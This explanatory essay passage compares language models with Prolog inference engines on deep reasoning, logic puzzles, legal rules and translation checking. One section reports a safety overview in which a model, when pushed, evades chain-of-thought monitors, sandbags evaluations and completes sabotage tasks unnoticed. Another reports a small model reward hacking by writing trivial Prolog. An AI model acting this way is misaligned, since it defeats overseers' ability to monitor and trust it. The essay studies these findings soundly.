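Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. In the depth-4 example, this would mean asking about t(o1), which needs only two rules, with the whole program still in the prompt. Four open-weight models answered 600 of these questions.

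| Depth of question | Accuracy when the prompt grows with depth | Median prompt length | Accuracy with a fixed prompt of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 tokens | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 tokens | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 tokens | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 tokens | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 tokens | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 tokens | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 only asks whether a certain fact is in the list. The models almost never got this wrong in a short prompt, but in the longer one they were wrong about one time in seven. At depth 10 in the same prompt, their accuracy was another 17 percentage points lower. In a statistical model of these results, length and depth had significant effects of similar size. The test doesn't include GPT-5.5 or anything deeper than depth 10, so the relative effects of length and depth could be different where the strongest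 models fail.

A language model seems more likely to miss a fact when there is more text around it, while an inference engine can look the fact up in an index with no risk of missing it. This matters for practical rule bases because most of the rules in a large one are irrelevant to any given question.

### The compounding-error argument

People often explain language models' failures on long proofs by the accumulation of errors. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step ruins the result, it gets a t-step proof right with probability pᵗ. A model that is right on 99% of steps gets a 20-step proof right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

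Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task a model can complete with a given probability s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln s / ln p.

With a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), a model can complete about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, had used similar assumptions in 2023 to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

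The calculation assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict them.

In these experiments, a model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of its total still being correct after 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

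Accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Errors made later errors more likely, so the simple calculation was too optimistic here.

It can also be too pessimistic. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Self-correction would help further. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, its chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 82% to 98%.

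Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could perform in one turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Addition is an unusually easy test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas in a proof it has to match each goal to the right rule.

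### Logic puzzles that need search

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on logic grid puzzles, which require search, unlike PROLONG's problems. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants have different names, drinks, hobbies and so on. Clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" narrow the possibilities to one solution. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each.

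The researchers also measured difficulty by running Z3, a widely used constraint solver, and counting how often it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Forward chaining is usually enough for puzzles that Z3 solves without backtracking. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, and a model gets credit for a puzzle only if it fills in the whole grid correctly.

| Model | All puzzles | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
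|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The first two are reasoning models and the other two are not. The figures for o1 are slightly high because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result. All four models are now old, so their scores don't show what current models can do on the same puzzles.

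The results suggest why written reasoning helped. An earlier version of o1 wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o, a model without extended reasoning. The o1 version used roughly 400 tokens for each contradiction Z3 had encountered, up to about 20 contradictions. Beyond 30 contradictions, the length of its reasoning levelled off even though the puzzles kept getting harder.

GPT-4o often produced a right answer but couldn't identify it as right. It solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one attempt, and at least one of 128 attempts was right for 69.1% of them. But choosing the most common answers among 32 attempts solved only 38.0%, and asking the model to check its own work solved 33.0%. Once someone has formalised the clues, a short program can check a completed grid against them, so it could have picked out the right attempt.

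### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a more dramatic failure. They gave reasoning models four puzzles with simple rules and gradually increased the size of the puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

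Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain problem size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same size. An inference engine only follows a procedure that someone has written down, so this result is directly relevant to whether a model could replace one.

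Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test was at fault. At ten tokens per move, the full solution for more than 12 or 13 disks wouldn't fit into 64,000 tokens, and a model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer short. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a three-person boat. This is impossible with more than five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving those cases. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

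Claude Opus, a language model, wrote most of Lawsen's comment. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses the comment as a joke full of errors. But the objection about the river-crossing puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to at most five pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

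The objection about output limits is weaker. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's rate, and the models typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limits and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. That misjudgment could explain an answer that stops early, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

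A replication supports parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The study covers one model, with ten trials for each puzzle size.

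The Hanoi failures are also evidence against a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake after about the same number of moves in both cases.

Critics also asked why the models weren't allowed to use tools. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure the models' own reasoning. That is reasonable, but Lawsen's small experiment is more useful to someone who needs a correct solution. The models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi even though they couldn't carry out the procedure themselves, and an ordinary interpreter could then run it to produce all 32,767 moves without a mistake. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen the program many times. They might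 do worse at writing a program for unfamiliar rules.

Marcus also cites a later experiment at Tufts University with a robotic version of the puzzle. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural system. The hybrid succeeded 78% of the time with four blocks, which it hadn't seen before, while the neural systems never did. The neural systems were models that control robots from camera images, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this one task.

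### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Unlike a deterministic engine, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, which should make the output identical each time, but in practice the output often still varies.

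The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two texts can end up very different.

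Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that a model's answers to the same prompt vary because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order of additions that suits the size of the batch. That order can affect the result, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the post shows that this isn't the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

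*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors can also change a model's output. It reports that this variation is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum thread on the lab's post, both titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the standard software produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of one prompt, while the new routines produced only one. In another test, the new routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that server software for language models has begun to adopt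 such routines.

*LLM-42* (2026) proposes another remedy, verified speculation, which checks provisional output before accepting it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether further training can widen the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens, so that rounding is less likely to reverse their order. None of these methods deals with the deliberate randomness at higher temperatures. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that developers have to fix the starting value, or seed, of the random number generator to make that randomness repeatable.

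Developers can make a language model repeatable if they control the server and accept some loss of speed, but this doesn't ensure that its answers follow from the rules. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of them. A repeatable model can also give a different answer when a prompt is reworded, because the input has changed.

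### Written reasoning and derivations

A reasoning model's written steps may omit or misstate the real reasons for its answer, even when they look like a derivation.

PROLONG allows a direct test because each unprovable question fails on one altered fact that the researchers know. GPT-5.5's reasoning identified that fact in only 34 of its 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22. Another 21 answers attributed the failure to something that was provable, 15 gave a vague or incomplete proof, and 14 gave no reasoning.

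OpenAI shows users only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have found the missing fact in some cases where the summary left it out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, did worse, identifying the right missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. It also answered "unprovable" to nearly every provable question, so most of those 91 were probably right by accident.

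Shojaee and colleagues cite evidence that a model's reasoning and its final answer can disagree, including a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

An outsider can still check the explanation. Each predicate in PROLONG has at most one rule, so a chain of at most 22 steps from the question to the missing fact is enough to prove that the question is unprovable. A short program could check such chains, accepting correct explanations and rejecting those that attribute the failure to a provable condition. With several rules per predicate, the explanation would have to rule out every alternative, and checking it would take longer.

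Developers also read a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to do something harmful, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this is harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

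These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says preserving its ability to monitor reasoning remains a core goal. But Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning steps at all.

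There is still a good case for treating written reasoning as evidence, because models need it for long tasks. In the running-total experiments, large models without it couldn't get past six steps, so on longer tasks the text probably contains intermediate results that the model uses. This fits OpenAI's view that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

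Monitoring also seems to work in practice, although the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI. A blog post by the marketing company Winsome Marketing describes an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations, in which monitors given a model's reasoning did much better than monitors given only its actions. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says such monitoring has helped it reduce misbehaviour. Gizmodo also mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

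A monitor can be useful if it catches most misbehaviour, even when some of the reasoning is misleading. But an auditor who wants to know why the rules refused a particular application needs the actual grounds for that refusal, which GPT-5.5's summaries usually didn't give.

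## The engine as a reasoning tool for a model

An inference engine can't start until someone has formalised the case, and a language model can do that. In two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, the model translated an English problem into logic, and a separate solver drew the conclusions. In newer systems, the model can call the engine as a tool repeatedly while it works.

### One call from start to finish

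*PrologMCP* describes a server that lets a model load, run and correct Prolog programs. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, so developers don't have to build a new connection for every model.

Suppose a user types the release rules and facts in English and asks whether app may be published. One call then goes like this:

1. The model writes a Prolog program and a query, `may_publish(app)`.
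2. The server starts a separate Prolog process, loads the program, and returns any error messages with line numbers.
3. The server runs the query within fixed limits on time and depth. It returns success, failure, or a message that the query reached a limit.
4. If something went wrong, the model corrects the program and tries again. Otherwise it turns the result into an answer for the user.

The engine catches some mistakes. If the model uses `depends_on` in R2 but writes the facts as `depend_on(app, lib)`, Prolog reports an error because `depends_on` is undefined. The server can suggest predicates with similar names, and the model can replace the faulty lines without reloading the rest.

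If the model gets the names right but swaps the arguments, writing `depends_on(lib, app)` and `depends_on(key, lib)`, the program still loads and the query runs. Prolog finds nothing that `app` depends on, so it reports that `app` may be published. No error message prompts the model to correct the mistake.

A model's instructions can also suppress useful errors. PrologMCP's prompt requires the model to declare any predicate that appears only inside a "not" and has no definition, because Prolog would otherwise stop with an error. If a model misspelt "affected" in R3 and then declared the misspelt word, Prolog would raise no error and R3 would allow every reviewed library.

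### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, the model writes the rules, the facts and the query. This needs no preparation, so it suits a rulebook that someone will use only once. However, nobody checks the rules before the engine applies them.

In a second design, people write the rules beforehand, and the model supplies only the facts of the case and a query. The model has to express the facts in the form the rules use. If it writes `compromised(key)` where R1 tests for `revoked(key)`, R1 never applies.

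A third possibility is that the model answers in ordinary language and the engine checks the answer before the user sees it. Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, on Bedrock, its platform for building AI applications. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the method behind it, in which a language model translates a written policy into formal rules and restates each rule in ordinary language. A company that adopts such a service still has to check whether the formal rules match its policy.

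The checker can also use hand-written rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a user's request and the reply, and estimates the probability that each policy-relevant fact is true. ProbLog, a version of Prolog that handles probabilities, then works out what the policy implies. On XSTest, a safety benchmark, the unprotected model complied with 22.0% of unsafe requests. A second model acting as judge reduced this to 6.0%, and the rule-based check reduced it to 0.5%. Another language model scored the results. A filter that blocked everything would score 0%, so the result has to be read together with how many harmless requests the system refused. Chatterji and Wang acknowledge a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

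### PrologMCP on PARARULE-Plus

PrologMCP tests the first design on PARARULE-Plus, a set of computer-generated problems about people and animals. A typical rule is "If someone is bad and sad then they are poor". The problems need two to five steps, far fewer than the deepest ones in PROLONG.

The problems are difficult because they treat "not" in an unusual way. In a rule, "not dull" means that the original facts don't list the person as dull, even if the rules later show that the person is. In a question, "not dull" has its normal closed-world meaning. In one problem, the facts don't list Charlie as dull, but the rules imply that he is. Under other rules, anyone who is not dull is kind, and anyone who is kind is smart. By the dataset's convention, Charlie is smart. Claude reached that answer, but OpenAI's o4-mini worked out that Charlie was dull and answered that he was not smart, as ordinary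 Prolog would have done.

To solve this problem, the developers used the translator's prompt to instruct the model to record every original fact twice, for example as `big(alan)` and `initially(big, alan)`, and to write every "not" in a rule as a test of `initially`. They explained the same convention in English to the models that worked without Prolog.

| System | Accuracy (400 problems) | Tokens | Seconds | Accuracy (200 hard problems) | Tokens | Seconds |
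|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.988 | 849 | 3.6 | not tested | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 1.000 | 957 | 4.6 | 0.95 | 1,345 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 1.000 | 1,426 | 5.1 | 1.00 | 1,548 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.762 | 655 | 1.0 | not tested | – | – |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 0.998 | 1,548 | 11.3 | 0.94 | 2,070 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 1.000 | 1,189 | 4.2 | 0.99 | 1,192 | 3.1 |

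GPT-4.1 scored 0.762 alone and 1.000 with Prolog, but without Prolog it was told to answer in one word, which left it no room to work through the problem. With Prolog, it wrote about 300 tokens per problem. Claude was also told to answer in one word but sometimes explained its reasoning anyway, which may be one reason it did so much better than GPT-4.1 without Prolog. Reasoning models are a fairer comparison, and they made only one mistake between them on the 400 problems.

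On each of the 200 hard problems, ordinary Prolog negation either gives a different answer from the dataset's or never finishes, so a literal translation would have failed on all of them. The translators did well because people had already worked out the encoding. The result is good evidence that an engine applies an unusual convention consistently once someone has encoded it, and that reasoning models sometimes slip back into the usual one, but it doesn't show that a model would have found the encoding by itself.

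The correct answer to all 200 was "false", and the Prolog agent answers "false" whenever its query fails. A program that left out an important fact could therefore still give the correct answer. Both translators also got all 400 ordinary problems right, including those whose answer was "true", which is some evidence that they weren't leaving out important facts.

GPT-4.1 with Prolog got two of the hard problems wrong. No run ended in an error, so in both cases a program must have run normally and given the wrong answer. Every translation loaded at the first attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can use the server's error messages to repair a program.

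The effect on cost and speed depended on the model. On the 400 problems, Claude used about 50% more tokens with Prolog than with extended reasoning and took slightly longer. GPT-4.1 with Prolog was cheaper and much faster than o4-mini, but the savings can't be credited to Prolog alone because these are different models.

### Training a small model to use Prolog

Small models often write poor Prolog, which is rare in their training text. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used reinforcement learning to try to improve the Prolog written by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model wrote several programs for each problem, and training made it more likely to write programs like those that earned the highest reward. The researchers took 1,750 problems for training and 375 for validation from GSM8K, a collection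 of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They compared four prompts, three reward schemes and four ways of running the programs.

The most accurate combination scored 89.87% on the validation problems. It rewarded the model for correct answers and the right format, and gave it up to 20 tries to produce a program that returned a number. Supervised training on existing Prolog solutions reached at most 79.2%.

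But only 1.6% of the programs from the most accurate combination passed a basic check of their structure. To pass, a program had to define at least one predicate besides the one that reports the answer, and contain at least one arithmetic constraint. The model had learned to solve the problem in English and use Prolog only for the last calculation. For a shop that has 16 eggs and sells 7, the difference would look like this:

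```
% passes the answer along
solve(X) :- {X = 16 - 7}.

% shows what the numbers mean
eggs(16).
sold(7).
solve(X) :- eggs(E), sold(S), {X = E - S}.
```

Both programs return 9. An auditor who has only the first can't tell whether 16 and 7 were the right numbers to subtract. The reasoning is again in the model's text, which has the trust problems described in the previous section.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model earned the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When their prompt required the model to name every number, 94.67% of programs passed the structural check, but accuracy fell to 66.93%. They conclude that developers have to choose between accuracy and programs that people can audit.

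Their own results suggest the choice need not be so stark. One combination paired an instruction for the model to review its reasoning with a reward for well-structured programs. Its accuracy was 87.73%, only about two points below the best, and 91.47% of its programs passed the check. But a program can pass while leaving most of the reasoning in English, and these programs resembled the reference solutions much less than those from the stricter prompt did.

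The overall benefit of the training is also uncertain. The best version scored 80.21% on GSM8K's official test set, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 91.6% without this training.

### Tax law with human-written rules

The clearest comparison of model-written and human-written rules comes from tax law. Nils Holzenberger and colleagues introduced the SARA benchmark in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). SARA consists of nine sections of the US tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguities, and 376 invented cases. They translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, a practice that goes back to 1980s translations of the British Nationality Act and Canada's Income Tax Act.

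*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that running these Prolog translations gives the correct answer every time. This checks the dataset more than it tests Prolog, because people had already interpreted the text when they translated it. That interpretation was the difficult part for neural networks. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) reports that BERT, an early language model, did only slightly better than always choosing the more common answer.

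*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested three methods on the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both into Prolog. In the third, it translated only the case, and the engine applied a hand-written Prolog version of the statutes. The third method also gave the model hand-made translations of the five most similar cases.

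The table shows how many answers were correct, wrong and missing, in that order. An answer counted as missing if the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds.

| Model | Calculates the tax itself | Writes all the Prolog | Uses human-written rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
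| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

An engine didn't reliably help when the model also had to write the rules. Four of the five models got fewer cases right than when they calculated the tax themselves. But all five gave fewer wrong answers, because many bad programs failed to run and so produced no answer. This is useful in a field where a wrong answer is worse than none.

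Four of the models did best with human-written rules and examples. GPT-4.1 did better than the reasoning model o3, and DeepSeek-V3 did far better than its reasoning counterpart, R1. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may teach models to work through the problem when they only need to translate it.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples. They are partly linked, since the statutes accept facts only in a particular form and the examples show the model that form. The 87 correct answers therefore depended on more human work than writing the rules.

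The researchers also estimated what the mistakes would cost a company that took responsibility for them. An overpayment costs the full amount overpaid, a large underpayment costs a penalty of 20%, and a missing answer costs $270, the average American's cost of filing a tax return. With human-written rules, GPT-5 cost $15.78 per return, compared with $299.11 when it calculated the tax itself. Because the cost depends on the size of each mistake, GPT-4.1 cost about $248 with these rules, with a very wide margin of error, even though it made one fewer mistake than GPT-5. These figures exclude the work of translating the statutes and examples.

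A company could also accept an answer only if two methods agree. GPT-4.1's own calculation matched the result from the human-written rules in 47 cases, and the answer was right in all of them. The other 53 cases went unanswered at $270 each, so the average cost was $143 per case, which is still less than the $248 for the human-written rules without this check.

### Rules written afresh for every case

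*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) again removes the human-written rules. A model that uses Prolog has to write the rules itself for each of the benchmark's 6,232 tasks, which cover taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals.

On the 35 hardest tax calculations, no model scored above 44.4%. Prolog raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 15.9% to 44.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41.2% to 21.9%. With so few cases, the margins of error are around 15 percentage points either way. Worked examples made a large difference on the baggage fees, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2% without Prolog, 5.7% with Prolog alone, and 85.8% with Prolog and worked examples.

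Many of the failed programs ran normally and gave wrong answers. Dou and colleagues classified the mistakes in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the mistakes involved the wrong legal rule, so a correct rule base could have prevented most of them. In the tax calculations with examples, 42% came from misstating the facts of the case, which correct rules would not prevent.

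The benchmark may contain undetected mistakes. A language model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept those that ran and gave the known answer, checking only a sample by hand. For a yes-or-no question, a program with a wrong rule can give the known answer by luck.

### Programs that run and misstate the problem

The main objection to using an engine as a tool is that it guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the program it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly et al., 2026) measured how often a translation into such a program runs and gives the expected answer but is still wrong.

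Suppose a model writes R2 as "X is affected if X depends on Y and Y is *revoked*". If someone asks about lib, the program correctly answers that lib is affected, because lib depends directly on the revoked key. The mistake appears only when someone asks about app, which is one step further from the key. A test that checks only lib can't distinguish this rule from R2.

To find such mistakes, the researchers compared each translation s with a reference translation r. The two are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false, so a solver checks that neither "s and not r" nor "r and not s" can be true. Of 950 translations by language models, all of which ran, 260 gave the expected answer but were not equivalent to the reference.

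That is 27%, a worrying share, although the answers in these cases were right. The faults would matter if someone reused the program for another question. Some of the 260 may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text, since only readings that match the reference count as correct in the test.

Five of the paper's eight authors work at Amazon Web Services, and the paper lists Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks among the systems built this way. It doesn't evaluate Amazon's product, whose error rate could be higher or lower.

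Singh and colleagues trained a language model to detect faulty translations when no reference is available. They scored each detection method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a faulty one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does looking only at the solver's answer, which is the same for both translations. Their detector scored 0.961, and comparing answers from five attempts scored 0.863.

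The detector was much weaker on some unfamiliar styles of problem, scoring 0.642 on one dataset. It was also worse than an ordinary language model at predicting how a panel of other models would interpret the original text. In a full system that used the detector, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 76.8%, but 9.3 of those 11.3 points came from voting among five attempts, which doesn't need a detector.

Another way to check the formal version is to translate it back into English and then into logic again. If the two logical versions disagree, at least one of the translations introduced an error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this method to Texas transport and wildlife law. Under the paper's full repair system, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

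A round-trip check can still miss a mistake in the first step. If a model turns "over 65" into "under 65", an accurate translation back into English will read "under 65", and the second formal version will agree with the first. This may help explain why back-translation scored only 0.578, barely better than guessing, in a comparison by Singh and colleagues.

Disagreement between independent translations can reveal that the original text is ambiguous, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found with requirements for medical devices. In its tests of question answering, the most useful feedback for repairing a faulty translation was a concrete counterexample from the solver. For the release rules, a counterexample might be a library that the program allows even though it is two steps away from a revoked key, which a person can judge without reading any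 logic. Even so, the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (October 2026) describes checking the meaning of a translation as an open problem.

### Errors per step and errors per translated rule

An engine replaces mistakes in reasoning with mistakes in translation, so whether it helps depends on how many of each there would be. Suppose a model gets each reasoning step right with probability p and needs t steps. With an engine, it gets each translated item right with probability q and has to translate n items. Under the simple compounding-error assumptions from the previous section, which real models don't fully satisfy, its chances of success are

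pᵗ without the engine and qⁿ with it.

In the earlier chain of 100 objects, each object depends on the next and the last is revoked. Showing that the first is affected takes 100 steps, so a model working without an engine at 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time. With an engine, and with the facts already in a database, the model has to translate only R1, R2 and the question. At 99% accuracy per item, it succeeds 97% of the time. Even at 72% per item, it would do as well as it does without the engine.

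If the facts are in a written report, the model also has to translate 99 dependencies and one revocation. With 103 items to translate, its chance of success falls to 36%, slightly lower than when reasoning without the engine. Copying a simple fact is probably easier than applying a rule, so a real model might do better. But the engine's advantage is greatest when a few rules apply many times, or when the facts are already formal.

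Reusing human-written rules can reduce mistakes because the model no longer has to get the rules right in every case. Consider a policy with 30 rules and cases that each involve five facts, all of which matter to the answer. If the model translates all 35 items with 99% accuracy per item, it makes at least one mistake in about 297 of 1,000 cases. If the 30 rules are already correct and the model translates only the facts, it makes a mistake in about 49.

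A reviewed rule can still be wrong, and then it is wrong every time. If one faulty rule affects a tenth of the cases, the number of mistakes rises from 49 to about 144. That is still half as many as before, and fixing that rule corrects all the extra mistakes. Mistakes in freshly written rules have no common cause, so people have to find each one separately. This fits the SARA results, where human-written rules and examples reduced GPT-4.1's wrong answers from 31 to 8, although the examples account for part of the reduction.

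All this depends on the quality of the review. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to formal rules about who may use which cloud resources. The reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task was only 39%, but it rose to 93% when a tool gave them a readable description of exactly which requests the rules allowed. Asking an expert to approve the formal text alone may therefore achieve little.

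A model can still reduce the work of writing the rules. In Bowers and colleagues' argument system, a user describes a new rule in English and a model drafts the formal version. Software rejects drafts that are malformed or use unknown names, and a second model call checks for mismatches with the user's request. The user then sees the draft as both a sentence and a formula, and decides whether to add it. Once the user has approved a version, it no longer matters that the model might draft the rule differently another time.

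### Longer reasoning and Python

A developer who wants better answers could also let the model reason longer. On PrologMCP's 400 ordinary problems, this worked as well as Prolog. On the SARA cases, GPT-5 got 76 right by itself but only 53 when it had to write all the Prolog. The benefit of an engine seems to shrink as models improve. Mellgren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Prolog raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4%, but GPT-4's only from 92.0% to 95.2%.

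More reasoning isn't a dependable solution either. Dou and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve results on their legal tasks, and PrologMCP's reasoning models kept making mistakes about negation even with explicit instructions. Longer reasoning also doesn't produce a derivation for an auditor. If a model gets 95% of cases right with either longer reasoning or an engine, a tax office that has to justify its decisions still has a reason to prefer the engine, provided the rules actually produce the decisions.

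Python is a more serious alternative, because models have seen far more of it and it handles arithmetic well. Models couldn't write Python in any of PrologMCP's three test conditions or with any of the three methods in the SARA study, so the results can't show whether models benefit from Prolog in particular or from running any program at all.

The two languages ask a model to do different things. In Prolog, two lines state when an object is affected, and the engine does the search. In Python, the model has to write the search as well:

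```
def affected(x):
    seen, todo = set(), [x]
    while todo:
        y = todo.pop()
        if y in revoked:
            return True
        if y not in seen:
            seen.add(y)
            todo += depends_on.get(y, [])
    return False
```

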